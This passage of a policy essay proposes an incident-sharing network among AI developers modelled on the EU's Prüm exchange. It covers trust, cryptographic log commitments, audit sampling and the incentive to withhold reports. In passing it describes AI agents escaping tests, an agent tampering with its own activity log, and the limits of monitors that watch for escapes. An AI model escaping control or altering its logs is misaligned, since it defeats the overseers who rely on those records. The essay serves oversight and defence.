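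If A adopts B's repair and later releases a safer product, B might accuse A of theft. A's lawyers might therefore not let its engineers read B's answer. To prevent this, the contract should give every member the right to use any repair that another member shares.

Companies can also claim secrecy too often. When developers publish safety documents under SB 53, they may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. B could follow the same rule when it redacts an incident report, so that an auditor could later check whether it had hidden an embarrassing mistake.

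The AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code they obtain through their work. California must consider the risks to trade secrets and security before it passes a report to another part of government. These confidentiality duties should make developers more willing to talk to the authorities, but they also make it harder for the authorities to share what they learn.

Suppose B tells the AI Office about a flaw in widely used test software. The Act allows for public warnings, so the office could probably warn other developers without mentioning B. California's position is less clear, and its yearly summary could arrive many months after the flaw has let another agent escape.

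### How far access stretches beyond the EU

EU countries apply the same law on police data, so Austria doesn't have to study Spanish privacy law before it sends a fingerprint. Austria needs Spain's permission to pass Spanish data to a country outside the EU. The ban on classified information also prevents disputes over who has the right clearance.

The United Kingdom kept its access after leaving the EU. EDRi noted in 2022 that the UK was still connected to the original Prüm network and could be invited to join Prüm II. The post-Brexit trade agreement has a section on DNA, fingerprints and vehicle data. The UK had to pass an evaluation, and the EU can suspend the arrangement if British protection of personal data or fundamental rights seriously declines. It can also suspend the searches if it changes its Prüm rules and the two sides can't agree on an update.

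This arrangement was relatively easy because the UK already had the connections and had followed the same data-protection law for years. Two AI regulators that had never worked together would first have to set up the connections and agree on common data-protection rules.

The United States has reached similar agreements without sharing the EU's data-protection law. Since 2008 it has signed them with countries whose citizens can visit without a visa, starting with Germany, whose agreement drew directly on Prüm. Each side can check fingerprints against the other's records for a match. If there is one, it has to request the person's details, which the other side releases under its own law. The EU and the United States later agreed on common data-protection standards for police cooperation, which partly made up for the lack of a shared law.

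Visa-free travel gave the other countries a strong reason to sign, and it has also given Washington a way to ask for more. The US government now wants these countries to accept wider biometric searches by the end of 2026, for screening travellers and migrants as well as for investigating crime. A government or company that joins an AI network should expect similar pressure to widen the permitted uses, particularly from a partner that controls something it needs, such as early access to the most powerful models.

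The EU is in the best position to start a Prüm-style exchange between authorities. It already has a central office, national authorities, reporting duties and common rules on confidentiality. But most leading developers are American, so their most detailed records and the engineers who understand them are outside the EU.

In the United States, companies would more likely run the first searches among themselves under a contract, ideally with a business review letter. A federal agency could act as the contact point for California, New York and other states, much as a national contact point does in Prüm. The EU and the United States could then exchange bare matches on incidents reported to both. Classified reports, which might include the most worrying capability findings, would need a separate channel.

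China is a much harder case. Its 2021 rules on software flaws require suppliers to report a flaw to a government ministry within two days. They also prohibit giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations, except the supplier of the affected product. Chinese companies need official permission to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. A Chinese developer might therefore be unable to tell A about the flaw that let its agent escape. American firms would hesitate to send the developer a question, since they would have to assume the Chinese government could read it.

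The governments could still agree on a much smaller exchange. Each could name a contact to answer questions about a few kinds of emergency, such as an AI agent that is attacking computers in both countries and that nobody can shut down. The first message would need only the time, the affected addresses and a request to call back. Even this would require each side to decide in advance what its contact may reveal, because an official who has to consult several ministries may not be able to call back in time.

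## Trust: checking that "no match" is true

If Spain's computer reports a match, an Austrian examiner can compare the two fingerprints and reject a wrong one, but a report of "no match" leaves Austria with nothing to compare. Austria gets the same message whether Spain has no such print, its software overlooked the print, or somebody kept the record out of the search.

Prüm's members mostly deal with this by testing one another before they exchange any data. AI developers would need to do that too, but they would also need to keep checking afterwards, because a developer has more to gain from a false "no match" than a police force does.

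### How Prüm tests a new member

Switzerland and Liechtenstein are the latest countries to go through the procedure for fingerprints. The Council of the EU sent Switzerland questionnaires on data protection and fingerprint exchange in November 2024 and received the answers in May 2025. Both countries then did a pilot run with Austria. They had a joint evaluation on 21 January 2026 because Liechtenstein keeps all its fingerprints in the Swiss database. The evaluators' report reached the Council in April, and the Council allowed the exchange to start on 1 July, about 20 months after it sent the questionnaires.

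The pilot run tests "no match" directly. The Council of the EU's *Prüm Decisions* (2019), a report on a visit by German experts to London, includes the full results for the United Kingdom. The two countries used a standard Austrian set of fingerprints with known answers, which the British had loaded into their live database. Each side ran 24 searches, of which 21 should have found a particular record in the other country's system and three should have found none.

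Germany's searches found the right British record in 18 of the 21 cases. All three failures involved the same record, which searches using two other prints had found. After British staff recoded it, Germany repeated the searches and the record ranked first every time. When Britain searched German records, two searches never found the right one, even after several attempts, apparently because of how the German system had coded the ridge details. Both countries still counted the pilot as a success.

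Germany, the examiner, had started exchanging fingerprints under the original treaty, before this procedure existed, so the test exposed a fault in its system as well as in Britain's. It also showed that British screens could not display one type of print that Germany returned. The British had missed this in their own tests with the same Austrian data. An AI network could use the same kind of test, but it should agree on a pass mark beforehand.

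The laboratories' shared accreditation is a separate safeguard. The Home Office's *The Accreditation of Forensic Service Providers Regulations 2018* (2018) explains that it comes from a national accreditation body. The standard, EN ISO/IEC 17025, covers testing laboratories in general. In February 2026 the Council of the EU listed accreditation for every member state, except for DNA in Austria and fingerprints in Belgium, though these gaps may only be omissions from the list. Nothing comparable seems to exist for a developer's incident log.

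The Council of the EU and the European Parliament agreed to delete the rule behind the old evaluation once Prüm II's router provisions apply. Before then, eu-LISA must complete a comprehensive test of the router with the member states and Europol. Under the new rules, countries must also announce any outage immediately, send only data of sufficient quality, and correct or delete data within 48 hours of learning from the supplier that they are wrong. These checks are useful, but the router can work perfectly even when a search of one country's database misses a matching print. Most member states have already passed the old evaluation, but a new AI network would have no such history to rely on.

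### Why a developer has more to hide

The Spanish police usually gain nothing by hiding a match. The Austrian case may even help them solve one of their own.

Suppose developer A asks developer B whether one of B's agents has also escaped from a test. A truthful yes could expose B to lawsuits and regulators, and help a competitor. If nobody outside B knows about the escape, B may think it can safely answer no.

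Governments withhold data too. The UK at first refused to share the DNA profiles of suspects who had not been convicted. In 2019 the Council of the EU told it to review this policy within a year, or the Council would reconsider whether the exchange should continue. On 15 June 2020, the deadline, the British government said it intended to start sharing suspects' data from England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to UK Parliament's *Prüm* (2020). It was still consulting Scotland. By August the UK had made all its suspects' profiles available, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/1188* (2020).

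This pressure worked because everyone knew what the UK was withholding and the Council could end the exchange. If a government instead hid a single record, for instance to protect an informant, its partners would have much more trouble discovering it. B's position is closer to this second case.

Several countries still openly exclude some records from searches. According to the Council of the EU's overview, Portugal doesn't open suspects' DNA profiles to searches and Finland doesn't open suspects' fingerprints. Austria therefore knows that a "no match" from Portugal doesn't cover suspects' DNA. AI developers could easily do the same by each declaring which models, tests and dates its search covers, and whether it includes near misses. A developer that left out all internal tests would then at least not mislead anyone about them.

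### Four causes of a false "no match"

B's answer can be wrong because nobody noticed the escape, nobody recorded it, the report described it in words the search missed, or somebody deliberately left the report out.

If nobody noticed, B's answer is honest. Rules could require developers to monitor their agents continuously, perhaps with a second AI model that reads the activity logs and flags any contact with outside systems. The monitor would still miss some escapes, and an agent may tamper with its own log, as OpenAI's agents did. Recording network traffic on separate equipment would give B a second log that is harder for the agent to alter.

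An engineer might also notice the open route to the internet, close it and never write a report. Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing record. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research, breached companies, government evaluators and the AI firms' own disclosures. If victims and evaluators could add records to the network, A's search might find B's escape even though B had no report of it.

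But a victim has to know whose agent it was, and Hugging Face at first didn't. GovAI wants rules that make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Near misses usually have no victim, and evaluators see only the tests they run or get permission to examine.

Reports differ in wording, so the search needs test queries with known answers. An independent tester could write reports of fictional escapes, put them in each developer's searchable log and ask the other developers to find them. The tester would repeat this after every software update and mark the reports as fictional so that nobody mistook them for real ones. The UK kept its Austrian test prints for continuing checks. But fictional reports may be clearer than real ones, so the search might do better in the test than in practice. The test also cannot detect reports that B keeps outside its searchable log.

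Deliberate omission is the hardest cause to deal with, because B knows what the other checks test for. B could delete the report, rewrite it or keep it in a private file. An outside auditor would need a way to tell whether B had changed its log, and a list of events to compare the log with.

### Committing to a log

A cryptographic commitment lets B prove that it hasn't changed its log, without publishing the log itself. At regular intervals B publishes a short fingerprint of the whole log, which it calculates with a hash function. For a log of four reports, it could work like this:

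1. B adds a long random number to each report, so that nobody can guess the contents from the code, and hashes each one. This gives codes 1 to 4.
2. B hashes codes 1 and 2 together, and codes 3 and 4 together.
3. B hashes the two results together and publishes the final code.

If B later changes or deletes report 3, the final code will no longer agree with the published one. An auditor can also check report 3 without seeing the others. B supplies report 3, its random number, code 4, and the combined code for reports 1 and 2. The auditor recalculates the final code from these and compares it with the published one. In a log of a million reports, the auditor would need only 20 codes besides the report.

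B should publish the codes where everyone can see them, since otherwise it could give different codes to different people. B must also show that each new version of the log contains everything in the previous one, which takes a similarly short proof. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to expose falsely issued website certificates.

If B publishes a code every Friday, it can delete Tuesday's report on Thursday and leave no trace. A computer that records events automatically and publishes a code every hour would give B much less time to decide whether to delete a report.

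For exact keys, B can prove that "no match" is true of the log it has committed to. If the log is sorted by key, B can show A the two keys on either side of where A's key would be and prove that they are next to each other in the committed log, so A's key isn't there. An auditor has to confirm that B sorted the log correctly. In this simple version, B learns A's key, which private set intersection would have hidden.

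A commitment can't expose an event that nobody logged. If B's managers discuss an escape by phone and keep it out of the log, every code will still agree. A commitment also doesn't show that a report is truthful, only that B hasn't changed it since making the commitment.

### How many records an auditor should check

To find missing reports, an auditor needs a list of events that doesn't come from B's log. The list might combine victims' complaints, evaluators' findings and reports to authorities. The auditor picks some events at random and checks whether a search of B's log finds them.

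Suppose B withholds a share *f* of the events on a long list. The chance that B's log includes any one event is 1 − *f*, and the chance that it includes all *n* events in the sample is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The auditor's chance of catching at least one omission is therefore:

**1 − (1 − *f*)^*n***

If B withholds 5 percent and the auditor checks 60 events, the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of catching it. With only ten events, the chance falls to 40 percent. If B withholds just 1 percent, the auditor has a 45 percent chance of catching it with 60 events and would need to check 299 to reach 95 percent.

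A short pilot run can prove little. By the same calculation, a search system that misses 10 percent of the records it should find would still return all 21 of Prüm's known matches about 11 percent of the time.

The list is the main weakness of this method. Outsiders may know of only a few escapes at any one developer, and B would be most tempted to withhold the ones they don't know about. B could pass an audit of every known incident while hiding all its near misses that outsiders don't know about.

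A better list would come from records that B keeps for other reasons, such as the schedule of all its agent tests or its bills for computing power. The auditor could use the schedule to find the raw logs of each test and check whether any escapes lack a report. It would make more sense to have a language model read all the logs on B's own computers than to check a random sample, because if an agent escapes in only one test in a thousand, a sample of 60 tests has a 94 percent chance of containing no escapes.

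A missing report doesn't prove that B hid it. The auditor still has to find out whether anyone at B noticed the event, and what they did next. That takes interviews and access to internal messages, which B would probably grant only if a contract or the law required it.

Prüm offers little guidance on checking that "no match" is true. Under Prüm II, the EDPS must audit how eu-LISA and Europol process personal data at least every four years, and countries must monitor their own compliance and check their logs frequently. These checks mainly protect people from misuse of their data, and nobody has to sample Spain's case files to see whether its database has missed a match.

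### The temptation to hold back

A simple game shows why A and B might both withhold reports even if both would be better off sharing them. Each firm chooses whether to open all its reports to searches or leave out the embarrassing ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm gains 4 points when the other discloses fully, because it learns from the other's failures, and loses 3 points when it discloses fully, because of lawsuits and bad publicity. A firm that discloses only partially loses no points and gives the other firm nothing useful.

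| | B discloses fully | B discloses partly |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses fully** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −3, B gets 4 |
| **A discloses partly** | A gets 4, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A and B each do better by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 0, although each could have had 1.

Reciprocity can change this if an auditor examines both logs before each exchange and any firm it catches holding back gets nothing. If A discloses fully, B gets 1 by doing the same. By holding back, B gets 4 if it escapes detection and 0 otherwise, so B does better by disclosing fully only if the auditor catches more than 75 percent of offenders. By the formula above, checking 28 events would be enough if B withheld 5 percent of them. But reciprocity doesn't help a network get started. If A expects B to hold back, it has no reason to go first, so the founding members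 would have to open their logs at the same time.

A penalty works even if the other firm is dishonest. A firm loses 3 points by disclosing fully, so the expected penalty for holding back must exceed 3 points. If auditors catch half of all offenders, the penalty itself must exceed 6 points. It should be lower for a firm that finds and reports its own omission. But if firms were penalised only for reports they knowingly hid, some might avoid looking for omissions.

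Legal protection, such as the safe harbours that GovAI proposes, reduces what a firm loses by being honest. Suppose the loss falls from 3 points to 1. Two honest firms would then get 3 points each, but either could still get 4 by holding back, so protection alone doesn't remove the temptation. It does make the other measures much easier, because the expected penalty now has to exceed only 1 point, and reciprocity works if auditors catch more than 25 percent of offenders.

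A and B are equals in the game, but real developers are not. A firm whose models are far ahead may learn less from its rivals and have more to reveal. If it gained only 2 points from their reports and still lost 3 by disclosing its own, it would be better off outside even a completely honest network. It might stay in if the law required it to, or if a large customer refused to buy from firms outside the network.

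### Misuse by the firm that asks

The network would also have to protect honest members from one another's questions. A could ask about one type of failure after another until it knew where B's models were weak, then use that knowledge in a sales pitch. Requiring A to have an incident on file before it could search would help, but A could qualify by writing up a trivial event or inventing one.

Before its first fingerprint searches, the UK set up a gatekeeper, a team at London's Metropolitan Police that had to approve every outgoing request. The team would release half of each day's quota at each of two cut-off times, so that early requests couldn't use it all up. A similar team at A could block a curious employee's searches, but it would help less if A's managers wanted the information themselves.

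Outsiders could look for suspicious patterns instead. Prüm II provides for statistics on how many queries each country makes and how many confirmed matches lead to an exchange of core data. If A made 200 searches in a month and followed up only two of its 50 matches, the operator of an AI network would have good reason to ask why. Honest firms might also search heavily after a serious incident, so the pattern should lead to an inquiry before any punishment.

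Query logs are less useful if encryption hides what A asked. A could solve this by committing to its questions, much as B commits to its log. For each search, A would give the operator a hash of the question, the reason and a random number. The operator couldn't read them, but an auditor could later choose some searches at random and require A to reveal them. A would then have to show a real incident behind each one. The hash must come from the same question that A submits, so the network's software should calculate it rather than A.

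Sanctions could start with a lower quota and rise to suspension. The European Commission is considering something similar for a separate biometric exchange with police outside the EU. It could suspend or revoke access for partners that failed to meet the conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Europe seeks feedback on plan for sharing biometric data* (2026).

Suspending an AI developer would also hurt the others if its records disappeared from the network. In a group of six, each remaining member would lose one of the five logs it could search. It would be better to take away the suspended developer's right to search the other members' logs while still requiring it to answer their searches. A voluntary network could write this into its contract, but the developer could leave as soon as the contract allowed.
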